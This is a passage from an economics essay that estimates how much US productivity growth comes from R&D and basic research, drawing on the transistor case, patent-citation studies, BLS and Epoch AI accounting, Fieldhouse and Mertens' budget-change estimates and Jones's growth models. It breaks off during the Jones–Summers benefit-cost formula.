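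The device was still far from a useful product. Bell's staff made the early transistors by hand, and slamming a door could change how one performed. The group that included the semiconductor researchers had cost roughly half a million dollars a year in its first few years. Bell later spent more on making transistors reliable and cheap to produce than it had on the research project. When Nelson was writing, vacuum tubes still brought in about twice as much money as transistors.

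Learning by doing then continued for decades. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994), Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated that the cost of making memory chips fell by about 20% each time a firm's cumulative output doubled, the same rate Wright found for aeroplanes. Most of the fall in the price of computing came after the original discovery, as the small-improvements view implies.

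The history doesn't follow the linear model closely. Some of Bell's scientists cared only about the physics, while Shockley wanted both a theory and an amplifier, and he went back to the theory after an experiment gave an unexpected result. The Roots of Progress' *Shuttling between science and invention* also concludes from Nelson's paper that neither the research nor the researchers always fit the categories of basic and applied. Nelson said in 2006 that he used to believe basic researchers took little interest in applications, and that the case had changed his mind. But he thinks the linear model fits some fields, and gives biotechnology as an example in *A Science Funding Contrarian*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology.

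Without the basic research, someone might still have found the first transistor by trial and error, since Bardeen and Brattain found it partly by accident. It is much harder to see how anyone could have designed the junction transistor without quantum theory. Losing Bell Labs might have mattered less than losing the theory, because in 1948 two German physicists in Paris, Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, independently made a device much like Bell's first transistor.

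### Tracing products back to research

One technology can't show how often products depend on basic research. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (TRACES), a 1968 report by the Illinois Institute of Technology's research institute for the National Science Foundation, studied five innovations: magnetic ferrites (used in computer memories), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique in chemistry). It looked back about 50 years, and further when necessary. Project Hindsight, which had given undirected research almost no credit for new weapons, had looked back only about 20 years.

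The team identified about 340 important events in the history of these innovations. It classed about 70% as research without a practical mission, 20% as research with one, and 10% as development and application. The events in the first group were most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation, and about 90% of them happened at least ten years before it. So a study like Hindsight would have missed most of them.

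TRACES therefore shows that Hindsight's low figure depended heavily on how far back it looked. But TRACES's own 70% figure depends on the same choice. Researchers who trace a product back far enough will find fewer engineers and more scientists, because there was no product to engineer yet. The team also counted events without weighing their importance. Its five innovations weren't typical of the economy either, since an electron microscope depends far more on physics than a supermarket does.

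Mansfield instead asked companies what they couldn't have done without recent academic research. Niskanen and Kealey use his 1991 survey to argue that academic research matters little, but it also contains evidence on the other side. Firms couldn't have developed 11% of their new products without a substantial delay if the research hadn't been done, and another 8% had received very substantial help from it. An additional 6% of new processes had received the same level of help. The results varied widely by industry. In pharmaceuticals, 27% of new products would have faced a substantial delay, compared with 1% in oil.

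On average, about seven years passed between the academic research and the first sale of a product based on it. Mansfield's second survey, published in 1998, covered products introduced from 1986 to 1994. The share that would have been substantially delayed without academic research had risen to 15% for products and 11% for processes.

Mansfield's question comes closer than TRACES to measuring what firms would lose. But the answers depend on the judgement of company executives, who may not know where their engineers' ideas came from. A delay is also a smaller loss than a permanent one. On the other hand, the fifteen-year limit leaves out the older science that TRACES found so important.

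The academic research that companies value isn't always basic research. Nelson cites two later surveys, published in 1995 and 2002, in which R&D executives named the academic fields that had contributed most to their work. The executives mostly chose fields with practical purposes. Stokes called this kind of work "Pasteur's quadrant", after Louis Pasteur, who studied microbes both to understand them and to prevent disease. These fields also use results from physics and mathematics, so the survey answers probably understate how much companies benefit from less practical research.

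### Linking patents to scientific papers

Patents let researchers study far more inventions. A patent lists earlier work that bears on the invention, usually other patents and sometimes scientific papers. In *The Dual Frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones used these citations to connect 4.8 million US patents with 32 million research articles. They measured a patent's distance from science by counting the links in the shortest chain of citations from the patent to a paper. Clancy explains in *How useful is science* that a patent that cites a paper has a distance of one, and a patent that cites that patent but no papers has a distance of two.

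Ahmadpoor and Jones found that 61% of patents led back to a paper, and that 80% of papers with at least one citation led forward to a patent. The chains connecting them were typically two to four citations long. Jones told Kellogg Insight, a magazine from Northwestern University's business school, that he hadn't expected the 80% figure to be so high.

These figures show that science and invention are widely connected, but the longer chains may mean very little. Suppose each patent cites ten earlier patents, with no overlap. Three links back there are 1,000 patents, and only one of them has to cite a paper to give the original patent a distance of four. The paper might concern a minor feature of the earlier patent that has nothing to do with the later invention.

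Lee Fleming and colleagues used a more direct test in *Government-funded research increasingly fuels innovation* (2019). They counted a patent as relying on federal research if the government had helped to fund the invention, or if the patent cited a government-supported patent or paper. ITIF (2020), a think tank that studies technology policy, reports that the share of patents meeting this test passed 20% in 1997 and reached 28.2% in 2017. These shares cover more than basic research, because the federal government also pays for a lot of applied research and development. Some of the increase may come from longer citation lists, since a patent that cites more work is more likely to cite something the government funded.

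Patents vary widely in value, so it also matters which ones use science. Watzinger, Krieger and Schnitzer found that patents closer to science were more novel, and more likely to be either very valuable or nearly worthless. *Science quality and the value of inventions* (2019) reports that among patents building directly on science, those that used more highly cited papers were worth more. Science may therefore contribute more to the value of inventions than a count of patents suggests. But companies with better researchers may both read better science and produce better inventions, which would create the same pattern even if the papers made little difference.

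A citation doesn't prove that the inventor needed the paper. Applicants have reason to list anything relevant, because leaving something out can put the patent at risk. They may find a paper only after finishing the invention, and patent examiners add citations of their own. Citations can also understate the role of science. In surveys, 30% to 65% of the patents that inventors said relied on scientific research cited none. Hardly anyone designing a phone aerial would cite James Clerk Maxwell, whose theory of electromagnetism led to radio.

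Tracing also starts with successes. A historian who works backwards from the transistor will find the research that led to it, but not the projects that led nowhere. Even the 80% figure from Ahmadpoor and Jones leaves out papers that nobody cited. Because tracing misses failures, it can't show what a typical dollar of basic research achieves. It also can't show whether another scientist would soon have made the same discovery, or whether engineers would have solved the problem another way. To find out, economists would have to compare places or periods in which research spending changed with similar ones in which it didn't.

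## How large the measured contribution is

The contribution of research to growth can only be estimated, and several economists have done so. In one of the simplest calculations, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett's essay for Epoch AI on the value of AI attributes about 20% of US labour productivity growth since 1988 to all kinds of R&D. They combined a Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate for company-funded research with an estimate for public research from *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023).

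| Step | Points of growth a year, 1988–2022 | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labour productivity growth | 1.9 | BLS |
| TFP growth | 0.8 | BLS |
| Private R&D | 0.2 | BLS |
| Public R&D | 0.2 | A quarter of TFP growth, from Fieldhouse and Mertens |
| All R&D | 0.4 | 0.2 + 0.2 |

That makes R&D responsible for half of TFP growth and about 21% (0.4 / 1.9) of labour productivity growth. The two estimates use different methods and leave out different things.

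### Private research

The 0.2 points cover only spillovers to other companies, and only from R&D that private firms paid for. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Note on Public R&D and Productivity Growth* (2012) explains that BLS counts the workers and equipment used in research among the inputs it subtracts when it calculates TFP. If research is worth roughly what it cost the company, this subtraction also removes the company's own gain, leaving only spillovers in TFP.

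BLS doesn't detect these spillovers in the growth statistics. It calculates them with a formula:

contribution to growth = rate of return × increase in the R&D stock ÷ previous year's output

The R&D stock is past research spending, adjusted for inflation, minus an allowance for knowledge that has gone out of date. BLS assumes a 30% return, which it took from earlier studies of firms, industries and individual research projects. In 2016 the private stock grew by about $55 billion in 2009 prices. Thirty per cent of that is about $16 billion, or 0.14% of the sector's output. If BLS had assumed a 60% return, the contribution would have been twice as large with the same growth figures.

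The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution (1987-2016) and Stocks (1960-2016) of Research and Development (R&D)* gives an average contribution of 0.21 points a year for 1987 to 2016, so Epoch AI reported the figure correctly. The contribution fell from about 0.25 points a year between 1990 and 2007 to 0.14 points a year between 2007 and 2016, because the R&D stock was growing more slowly compared with output.

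Leaving out the company's own gain from its R&D makes sense if the aim is to explain TFP. It causes a problem when Epoch AI turns to labour productivity, which also grows through capital deepening, because some of that capital is R&D. BLS advises anyone who wants the total effect of R&D to consider both the spillovers and the value to its owners.

The BLS index for the contribution of R&D intensity to labour productivity gives a rough estimate of the missing part. In FRED's table, the index rose from 96.8 in 1987 to 102.3 in 2024, or about 0.15 points a year. If the index measures the gain to the owners of R&D, as it appears to, adding this growth brings the contribution of all research to about 0.55 points a year, or 29% of labour productivity growth instead of 21%.

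Epoch AI supports its calculation by comparing it with what firms spend. Capital deepening accounts for about 50% of labour productivity growth and private R&D for about 10%. Epoch AI estimates that the US spends about $5 trillion a year on the first and $1 trillion on the second, which is the same five-to-one ratio. But the 10% consists of benefits to other firms, which give a company no reason to spend more. The $1 trillion is also close to NCSES's total for all US R&D, and businesses fund only about three quarters of that. The agreement is therefore partly luck, although using the 0.15 points that firms keep would give a similar answer.

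### Using budget decisions to measure public research

The effect of public research on growth is harder to measure, because the research takes years to affect production and governments often change research budgets in response to the economy. For example, Congress gave the National Institutes of Health (NIH) extra money in the 2009 stimulus package, during a deep recession. An economist who compared that increase with later growth might mistake the recovery for an effect of the research.

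Fieldhouse and Mertens tried to avoid this by studying why Congress changed each budget. They collected the R&D budgets that Congress approved from 1947 to 2019 for the Defense and Energy departments, NASA, NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF). These five agencies account for about 90% of federal R&D spending. They found 257 large changes, defined as a rise of at least 5% or a cut of at least 2.5% after inflation.

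For each change, they read budget documents, speeches, committee reports and newspapers. They set aside 46 changes that Congress made because of short-term economic conditions, such as the 2009 increase for NIH. Congress made the other 211 for different reasons, such as reaching the Moon or reducing cancer deaths, so those changes are less likely to be a response to the state of the economy.

Next, they estimated what happened to productivity after these changes. A simplified version of their equation is:

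TFP h quarters later = constant + γ(h) × change in appropriations + effect of earlier conditions + error

The earlier conditions include past TFP, existing R&D capital, stock market returns and how fully firms were using their workers and machines. Including them should remove growth that people could have predicted without knowing about the budget change. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated the equation separately for each quarter up to 15 years ahead, so the values of γ(h) show how the effect changes over time.

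After a rise in nondefence appropriations, government R&D capital grew slowly and peaked 8 to 10 years later. TFP hardly changed for several years, but after 15 years it was about 0.2% higher for each 1% increase in government R&D capital. Other measures rose in a sensible order, with the number of researchers rising after about three years and the number of new science and engineering doctorates after seven or eight. Valuable patents began to increase before TFP did.

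Part of the 0.2% came from state and local governments, which built more schools, roads and water systems after these budget increases, perhaps because the economy was growing. Fieldhouse and Mertens subtracted the likely effect of this construction and were left with 0.11%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.09% to 0.15%.

The stock of nondefence public R&D has averaged only about 4% of GDP, so even a small effect on TFP implies a very large return per dollar. *The Returns to Government R&D* gives a preferred estimate of 171%, meaning that an extra dollar of R&D capital raises annual output by $1.71, although about 16% of the capital goes out of date each year and has to be replaced. Its estimates range from 140% to 210%, depending on the method. The 2023 version gave a range of 150% to 300%.

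Even with a return this high, more public research might raise the growth rate only slightly. In *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated that if Congress provided all the money for the research increases it authorised in the CHIPS and Science Act, productivity would be 0.2% to 0.4% higher after seven years or more. Spread over seven years, that is 0.03 to 0.06 percentage points of growth a year.

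The estimated return also depends heavily on the space race, when NASA received some of the largest increases. With NASA appropriations excluded, the estimate is 160%, but the confidence interval runs from 62% to 401%. Leaving out the late 1950s and early 1960s also makes the results less certain. Many other things changed in the American economy during those years, and the equation's controls for earlier conditions may not account for all of them.

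Estimates of the effect of defence research on TFP are inconclusive, ranging from negative to positive with very wide intervals. Secrecy may stop civilian firms from using the findings, or the benefits may take more than 15 years to arrive.

### Checking the total

Epoch AI's estimate of one quarter for public research matches the figure in an earlier summary by Fieldhouse and Mertens (2024), *Government-funded R&D produces long-term productivity gains*. Their December 2025 revision lowered this to about one fifth. Both figures are averages for the period since the Second World War, but Epoch AI applies the quarter to 1988–2022. The revision also has results for shorter periods, which fit those years better. The shares in the last column are calculated from the other two columns.

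| Period | TFP growth a year | Points from nondefence public R&D | Share of TFP growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1947–1969 | 1.98 | 0.48 | 24% |
| 1970–1989 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 26% |
| 1990–2009 | 1.15 | 0.19 | 17% |
| 2010–2021 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 22% |

The contribution since 1990 has been 0.19 percentage points a year, almost exactly the figure Epoch AI used. The match isn't perfect, because Fieldhouse and Mertens measure TFP for the whole business sector, while BLS leaves out farms. Fieldhouse and Mertens also assume that defence research contributed nothing, so 0.19 is too low if military work on computers and the internet raised civilian productivity.

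Adding the private and public figures could count some gains twice. Growth accounting credits each gain to its most immediate cause, so BLS warns against crediting public research for a gain already credited to the private technology built on it. Companies may also do more research when the government spends more. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that this second effect was small for nondefence research, where each federal dollar added at most 20 cents of private R&D capital. It is harder to rule out double counting from private technologies that build on public research.

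### The decline of public research

The economist Arnaud Dyèvre also estimated the effect of public research, but for individual companies instead of the whole economy. In a 2024 paper, which Fieldhouse and Mertens summarise, he matched the accounts of listed companies to their patents. The main difficulty was that success may itself lead companies to use more public research.

He dealt with this in two ways. First, he compared companies when an agency's budget changed, since those that rely on its field of research should feel the effect more than others. Second, he used differences in leniency among patent examiners, which mean that luck partly decides which inventions receive a patent. He found that public research made companies more productive and more innovative, with spillovers two to three times as large as those from private R&D.

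Dyèvre then used an economic model to estimate that the decline in government R&D spending explains about a third of the slowdown in US TFP growth since the war. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate the share at a fifth to a quarter. In their figures, annual TFP growth fell by 1 percentage point between 1947–1969 and 1970–1989, while the contribution of public research fell by 0.23 percentage points.

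Public research can explain a third of the slowdown without having produced a third of growth. Suppose it had contributed 0.4 of the 1.98 points of growth before 1970 and nothing afterwards. It would then account for 40% of the slowdown, but only 20% of growth in the first period and none in the second. Dyèvre's result is useful mainly because he used a different method and still found large spillovers. But his figure for the whole economy depends on his model, and his data leave out companies that aren't listed on a stock market.

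### 2% of patents and 20% of fluctuations

*The Public Origins of American Innovation* (Gazzani, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) sorts more than seven million US patents by who paid for the research and who owned the result. About 97% had no government involvement. The government funded and owned 1%, and it funded the remaining 2% while a university, company or other private organisation owned them. PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, belongs to this last group because the NSF supported the research at Stanford.

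Gazzani and colleagues studied how GDP and TFP changed after unexpected rises in patent filings between 1950 and 2015. When publicly funded but privately owned patents rose by enough to increase the total number of patents by 1%, GDP and TFP were about 0.2% higher after eight or nine years. For the same number of extra patents that were entirely private, the gain was no more than 0.1%. These are not typical changes, since publicly funded, privately owned patents are so rare that their number would have to rise by about half to increase the total by 1%.

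They also found that these patents explain roughly 20% of medium-term fluctuations in TFP and GDP. London Business School's article about the research, *Who really drives innovation*, misreports this as 20% of productivity growth. A later version of the paper, retitled *Where Do Technology Shocks Come From* (Gazzani, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), again gives the figure as "about one-fifth of medium-run fluctuations".

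To get the 20%, Gazzani and colleagues considered how far TFP ends up from what a forecaster would have predicted several years earlier. Sometimes it is higher and sometimes lower. They then calculated how much of the variation in these errors came with unexpected changes in the number of patents. The logic is easier to see in a simplified equation:

TFP growth = average growth + a × unexpected change in patents + other changes

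If the other changes are unrelated to patents, then:

share of fluctuations explained = a² × variance of the unexpected changes in patents ÷ variance of TFP growth

Average growth doesn't appear in the second equation. Suppose private research and practice raised TFP by 1% a year, while swings in publicly funded patents pushed growth up to 1.2% in some decades and down to 0.8% in others. The patents would explain all of the fluctuations but add nothing to average growth, because their ups and downs would cancel out over the whole period. Conversely, if growth averaged 1% a year and publicly funded patents contributed a steady 0.5 points of it, they would produce half of all growth and explain none of the fluctuations.

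The 2% is misleading too, because it makes public research look cheap. Gazzani and colleagues put the average research cost at $25.1 million per publicly funded patent and $0.82 million per private one. Much public research produces published papers and trained scientists instead of patents, so a patent count misses most of what the money pays for.

The difference is much smaller per dollar spent. Each dollar raises GDP by an estimated $8.86 when it goes to publicly funded innovation and $4.72 when it goes to private innovation. The 68% confidence intervals are wide and overlap, running from $4.60 to $13 for public funding and from $1.20 to $8.20 for private. The estimates assume a 15-year delay between research spending and filing a patent.

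Gazzani and colleagues describe their main results as correlations, although they got similar results with several other methods. For one check, they used the budget changes that Fieldhouse and Mertens had collected, so the two studies aren't fully independent. Together they are good evidence that public research has a high return, but neither supports the claim that 2% of patents produced a fifth of growth.

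### Estimates that found little effect

Other economists have found much less. In a 2003 study of its member countries, the OECD found that those with more business R&D tended to grow faster, but that publicly performed R&D brought no clear benefit. Kealey relies on this result, but the OECD was more cautious, noting that such comparisons may miss the benefits of basic knowledge because they may take a long time to reach production. Fieldhouse and Mertens' results suggest that this is a serious problem, since they found no effect on TFP for several years and the clearest effects after 8 to 15 years.

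A study that BLS reviewed in 2012 found the opposite. Guellec and van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie estimated that in 16 OECD countries from 1980 to 1998, a 1% increase in public R&D raised TFP by 0.17%, compared with 0.13% for business R&D. Studies of similar countries probably disagree about public research because the results depend on how economists allow for delays and for other differences between countries.

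BLS still assumed that public R&D earned a return of only 10%, compared with 30% for private R&D. It was reluctant to rely on a single study, and thought that much public research had little commercial use or had failed. BLS reasoned that if most projects achieved so little, the few successes must have been extremely valuable. Its examples were military support for early computers and the research behind the internet.

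On this assumption, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' (BLS) *Research and Development Contributions and Stocks in the Total Economy* attributes only 0.05 percentage points of annual growth from 1987 to 2016 to public R&D, about a quarter of Fieldhouse and Mertens' figure for recent decades. The rates of return differ much more, at 10% for BLS and 171% for Fieldhouse and Mertens, but BLS applies its rate to a stock of public R&D several times larger, because it includes defence research and assumes that knowledge stays useful for longer.

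The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the effects of legislation for Congress, has changed its approach since the work that Kealey cites. In *New Research Suggests Returns on Federal Investments in R&D Are Much Higher*, Agarwal reports a later criticism by Gullo, Page, Weiner and Williams that CBO treated R&D like any other investment and so might miss some of its benefits. Agarwal was writing for the Association of American Universities, whose members receive much of the federal R&D funding, but the criticism came from an academic working paper.

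According to Fieldhouse and Mertens, CBO's *Preliminary Analysis of How Federal Investment in Nondefense Research and Development* (2025) implies that each dollar of nondefence R&D adds $7.60 to GDP over time. Their own estimate of 171% works out at $7.43 on the same basis.

The following year, CBO economists and their co-authors described the new framework in *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D* (Campbell, Nelson and colleagues, 2026). Conversable Economist's *How Much Does Federal R&D Pay Off* (2026) explains that they used two approaches, one that still treated R&D as a stock of capital that pays off and wears out over time, and another that looked at the components of R&D separately. CBO is therefore no longer a good source to cite for the view that public research has little effect.

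The choice between these estimates makes a large difference to the total. The table compares them with labour productivity growth of 1.9% a year.

| Calculation | Points a year from R&D | Share of labour productivity growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLS figures for both private and public R&D | 0.25 | 13% |
| Epoch AI's calculation | 0.40 | 21% |
| The same, plus the gains that firms keep from their own R&D | 0.55 | 29% |
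| All TFP growth credited to R&D | 0.80 | 42% |

The 13% is approximate because the BLS figure for public research covers the whole economy, while its figure for private research covers only nonfarm business. The 42% is almost certainly too high, because TFP depends on management, learning by doing and the spread of existing methods as well as on R&D. Epoch AI notes, however, that some influential economists assume R&D causes all TFP growth. An estimate between 20% and 30% seems most reasonable, since the recent evidence on public research is stronger than the single study BLS relied on.

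### Basic research alone

None of these economists estimated the share of growth that comes from basic research. The figures below only illustrate how Epoch AI's 0.4 points a year for all R&D might divide between basic research and the rest.

Let b be basic research's share of R&D spending, and suppose that a dollar of basic research contributes k times as much to growth as a dollar of other R&D. Then:

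basic research's share of R&D's contribution = (k × b) ÷ (k × b + 1 − b)

NCSES's estimate for 2024 puts b at 14.6%.

| Assumption | Share of R&D's contribution | Points a year | Share of labour productivity growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic research is as productive as other R&D (k = 1) | 15% | 0.06 | 3% |
| Basic research is three times as productive (k = 3) | 34% | 0.14 | 7% |
| All public research is basic, and no private research is | 50% | 0.20 | 11% |

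The 3% is probably too low. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that the return on nondefence public research is about three times the best estimates for private research, and basic research makes up 34% of federal nondefence research spending, compared with 6% of private research spending. Gazzani and colleagues also found that patents citing more scientific papers tended to have larger effects on GDP and TFP, especially if the government owned the patents.

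BLS's figures for R&D stocks give a similar answer. BLS assumes that basic knowledge goes out of date more slowly, so basic research makes up a larger share of the stock than of annual spending. If private R&D returns 30% and public R&D 10%, as BLS assumes, growth in the stock of basic research accounts for about 29% of R&D's contribution between 1987 and 2016. Applying that share to Epoch AI's total gives about 6% of labour productivity growth.

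The assumption behind the 11% is wrong in both directions, because about two thirds of federal nondefence R&D isn't basic research and businesses now fund about a third of the basic research in the United States. The share could also be higher than 11%. If basic research alone explained why public R&D returns 171% and private R&D only about 56%, a dollar of basic research would be worth around 14 times as much as a dollar of other R&D, and basic research would account for about 15% of labour productivity growth.

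That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because federal agencies also try to get companies to use their results. A reasonable guess is therefore that basic research accounts for 5% to 10% of measured growth, though growth may depend on it more than that share suggests.

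## Whether growth depends on basic research more than its measured share shows

The estimate that basic research accounts for 5% to 10% of growth leaves out some of its indirect effects. If a new process makes it worthwhile for a firm to buy more machines, a growth accountant counts the machines as capital deepening and credits the research only with the rise in TFP. The accounts also don't measure how much growth would remain if research stopped.

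### How capital responds to technology

Solow's growth model gives a way to work out how much capital deepening is a response to TFP. Leaving aside changes in the make-up of the workforce, growth accounting starts from:

growth of output per hour = growth of TFP + α × growth of capital per hour

Suppose that people invest a fixed share s of output, and that a fraction d of the capital stock wears out each year. Then:

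growth of capital = s × (output ÷ capital) − d

If capital grows faster than output, the ratio of output to capital falls, and so capital grows more slowly. If capital grows more slowly than output, the ratio rises and capital speeds up. In the long run the two grow at the same rate, so "growth of output per hour" can replace "growth of capital per hour" in the first equation. Rearranging gives Solow's long-run result:

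growth of output per hour = growth of TFP ÷ (1 − α)

Capital deepening still makes up a share α of this growth, or about 35%, but all of it is a response to TFP. If TFP stopped growing, the growth from capital deepening would fade slowly, halving roughly every 15 to 20 years if capital wears out at 5% a year. The problem might therefore not show up in a decade of statistics.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, used this result to estimate the value of research. It multiplied the direct gain from higher productivity by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.35), or about 1.5, to include the extra machines.

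The same adjustment changes the BLS figures for 1987 to 2024, when output per hour grew by 2.0% a year.

| Source of growth | Points a year, usual method | Points a year, crediting capital to whatever caused it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TFP | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Labour composition | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Capital deepening | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Capital deepening accounts for the remaining 0.3 points, because capital grew faster than output, at 3.4% a year compared with 2.9%. Some of this contribution may also come from technology, since research made computers cheaper and firms bought more of them.

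Epoch AI credited R&D with half of TFP growth, and so with about 20% of labour productivity growth. If we also count the capital investment that R&D induces, it accounts for about 0.6 points a year, or 31% of growth over this period. In the long run of Solow's model, R&D accounts for half of growth, because capital can't outpace output forever and there is a limit to how much education people can get. Basic research's share rises from 5% to 10% to about 8% to 15% of past growth, and to between an eighth and a quarter of long-run growth.

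This is a good argument against treating investment as a rival explanation of growth, but technological progress also depends on investment. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, point out that an advance in microprocessors is useful only once someone builds microprocessors that use it. If firms stopped investing, much new technology would never reach production, and TFP would grow more slowly too.

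The adjustment applies to TFP growth from any source. If a factory's workers find a better way to use its machines, that can also make it worthwhile to buy more of them. The adjustment therefore makes research look more important relative to investment, but not relative to practice.

### When science and practice multiply

To compare research with practice, suppose that output is proportional to scientific knowledge multiplied by practical skill. Over a century, science doubles and practice quadruples, so output rises eightfold. Economists divide up this kind of growth with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

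log 8 = log 2 + log 4

If output rises eightfold through one doubling from science and two from better practice, science accounts for a third of growth. Without the advance in science, output would have risen only fourfold, leaving it at half its final level. Without the improvement in practice, it would only have doubled. Removing science therefore eliminates 57% of the total gain, and removing practice eliminates 86%. These shares add up to more than 100% because part of the gain requires both and is counted twice.

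Cutting the growth rate by a third, from about 2.1% a year to 1.4%, halves the final output after a century because the loss compounds. The effect on output is smaller over shorter periods. Output per hour in the United States rose by about 90% between 1988 and 2022. If basic research supplied a tenth of the annual growth rate, the rise without it would have been 78%. The difference is larger over two centuries. Jones and Summers cite an estimate that US income per person is 25 times its 1820 level. With a tenth of the growth rate missing throughout, it would be 18 times.

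Science can matter much more to growth than its share suggests, but only if practice stops working well without it. The table shows three ways science and practice might combine. In each, science doubles from 1 to 2 and practice rises from 1 to 4.

| How the two combine | Output if both grow | Output if only practice grows | Output if only science grows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either can replace the other (output is their average) | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
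| They multiply | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Neither can replace the other (output is the smaller of the two) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the last case, growth needs both science and practice, so removing either one stops it entirely. But only the scarcer one limits growth at any given time. The final doubling of practice, from 2 to 4, adds nothing because science hasn't kept up. The extra science would likewise have added nothing if science had risen to 4 and practice only to 2.

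The effects of practice and science probably multiply, roughly, over a few years, so more of one can make up for less of the other. Over many decades, they probably become harder to substitute. A factory can cut its costs for years without any new science, but the cuts slow down because each doubling of cumulative output takes longer than the last. Mokyr also thinks that growth before 1800 kept stalling because people didn't understand why their methods worked. These are reasons to expect growth to depend on science more over a century than over a decade, though nobody has measured how much more.

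Histories of single products can make science look more indispensable than it was. *Introduction to "Innovation and Public Policy"* (Goolsbee and Jones, 2022) traces ride-sharing companies back to mathematics that Bernhard Riemann developed in 1854. Einstein needed that mathematics for general relativity, which engineers use to adjust the clocks in the satellites that locate drivers and passengers. But engineers might have managed without Einstein's theory, because the satellite clocks gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground, and a team that noticed this could have corrected it without knowing the cause. They probably could not have built the atomic clocks without physics, though.

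### Crediting growth to the world's researchers

The economist Charles Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, used a different kind of growth accounting that gives research a much larger share. He assumed that researchers in five countries (the United States, Japan, West Germany, France and the United Kingdom) produce ideas that every country can use. In his model:

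new ideas each year = δ × (number of researchers)^λ × (existing ideas)^φ

Here δ is a constant. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the number of discoveries, because some researchers make the same discovery. φ determines whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. Jones assumed that φ is below 1, which means that the number of researchers must keep growing for the stock of ideas to grow at a constant percentage rate.

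The number of researchers in the five countries grew by 4.8% a year between 1950 and 1993, because their workforces grew and the share of workers doing research more than quadrupled. US output per hour grew by 2.0% a year over the same period. Jones divided that 2.0% as follows.

| Source | Points a year | Share of growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larger share of workers doing research in the five countries | 0.97 | 49% |
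| More education in the United States | 0.63 | 32% |
| Larger workforce in the five countries | 0.32 | 16% |
| Changes in capital per unit of output and in the share of workers producing goods | 0.08 | 3% |

Growth in the workforce counts toward ideas because it supplied more researchers. This brings the contribution of ideas to about 1.3 percentage points, or 65% of growth. A second method, which doesn't assume constant growth rates, gave about 70%. Capital contributes little in this accounting because Jones measured it relative to output, so when capital grows in response to something else, such as new ideas, that growth is credited to the original cause.

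Jones subtracted education and the small changes in the last row from total growth, which left 1.29 points. He assumed, without measuring it, that ideas from researchers had produced all of this remainder. Dividing 1.29 by the 4.83% annual growth in researchers gave 0.27 as the strength of the link between research and output. Better management, freer trade and learning by doing would all have raised the 1.29, so their effects would have been counted as research. When he assumed that a quarter of growth came from causes outside the model, research effort and education still explained at least 60%.

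He also said BLS credited R&D with only about 0.2 points a year partly because it left out federally funded research and assumed that knowledge goes out of date. Without those two choices, a social return of 20% to 50% on spending of 2% to 2.5% of GDP gives 0.4 to 1.25 points. Including the response of capital raises the range to 0.6 to about 1.9 points. Jones's figure falls within that range, though he describes his results as at the upper end of existing estimates.

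Jones's model also gives a rough estimate of what the United States would have lost with less research. If the share of workers doing research had stopped rising in 1950, TFP would have been 17% to 32% below its trend after fifty years, depending on λ. Stopping research altogether would have caused a larger loss. But most of the researchers in the model were scientists and engineers doing applied research and development, so these figures don't isolate basic research.

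Jones's later paper, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021), keeps the approach and adds the better use of people's talents as another source of growth. Arrow's point that people can share an idea helps explain why a small research workforce might support so much growth. Jones, following Paul Romer, gives the example that a million workers need a million computers, but the spreadsheet program they use has to be written only once.

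### Basic research that spreads across industries

In *Back to Basics* (2019), Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde tried to separate basic research from other research using a model of this general kind. In the model, the two kinds of research have different spillovers, which they estimated from data on research spending by French firms.

*Returns to Federal Funding of Basic Research* (Kortum, 2016) describes an earlier version of the model. In the model, basic research creates opportunities for applied research in the industry where it is done and in others. A firm that does basic research can use the results immediately but, as Nelson argued, it ignores most of the benefits to other industries. Universities do basic research too, but their discoveries raise output only after a firm finds an application.

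Kortum's slides include the predicted effects of several policies.

| Policy | Workers in firms' basic research | Workers in academic research | Annual growth | Gain in welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 0.53% | 0.52% | 1.34% | – |
| Subsidy for firms' basic research only | 5.3% | 0.5% | 1.75% | 3.0% |
| Equal subsidy for all research by firms | 1.54% | 0.49% | 1.70% | 0.8% |
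| Equal subsidy, plus the best level of academic funding | 1.5% | 0.7% | 1.72% | 0.8% |
| The same, if firms could apply academic results immediately | 0.9% | 3.3% | 1.92% | 3.1% |

When firms do ten times as much basic research, growth rises by about 0.4 percentage points a year, even though the share of workers in applied research falls from 8.9% to 7.5%. An equal subsidy for all research raises growth almost as much, but it takes more workers away from producing goods, so people gain less overall.

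In this model, extra academic research adds only 0.02 points to growth unless firms can apply it quickly. Growth in the model depends a good deal on basic research, but also on how closely researchers work with the people who use their results. The published version, Akcigit and colleagues' *Back to basics* (2021), is more favourable to public research, and finds that policies supporting it and its links with companies bring significant gains.

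The model uses French data to estimate how strong the spillovers are. But it assumes that basic research opens up opportunities for applied research, so its results can't show whether applied researchers would have found those opportunities anyway.

### A small share with a high return

Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers avoid modeling spillovers one by one by imagining that a country stops all research for one year and then resumes the same projects. The country saves a year's research spending but reaches every later level of income a year late. If research causes all growth in income per person, then income per person is lower by one year's growth in every future year.

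Let g be the growth rate, r the discount rate (the rate at which people value future income less than present income) and x/y research spending as a share of GDP. A permanent loss of g is worth g/r today, so:

benefit ÷ cost = (g ÷ r) ÷ (x/y)

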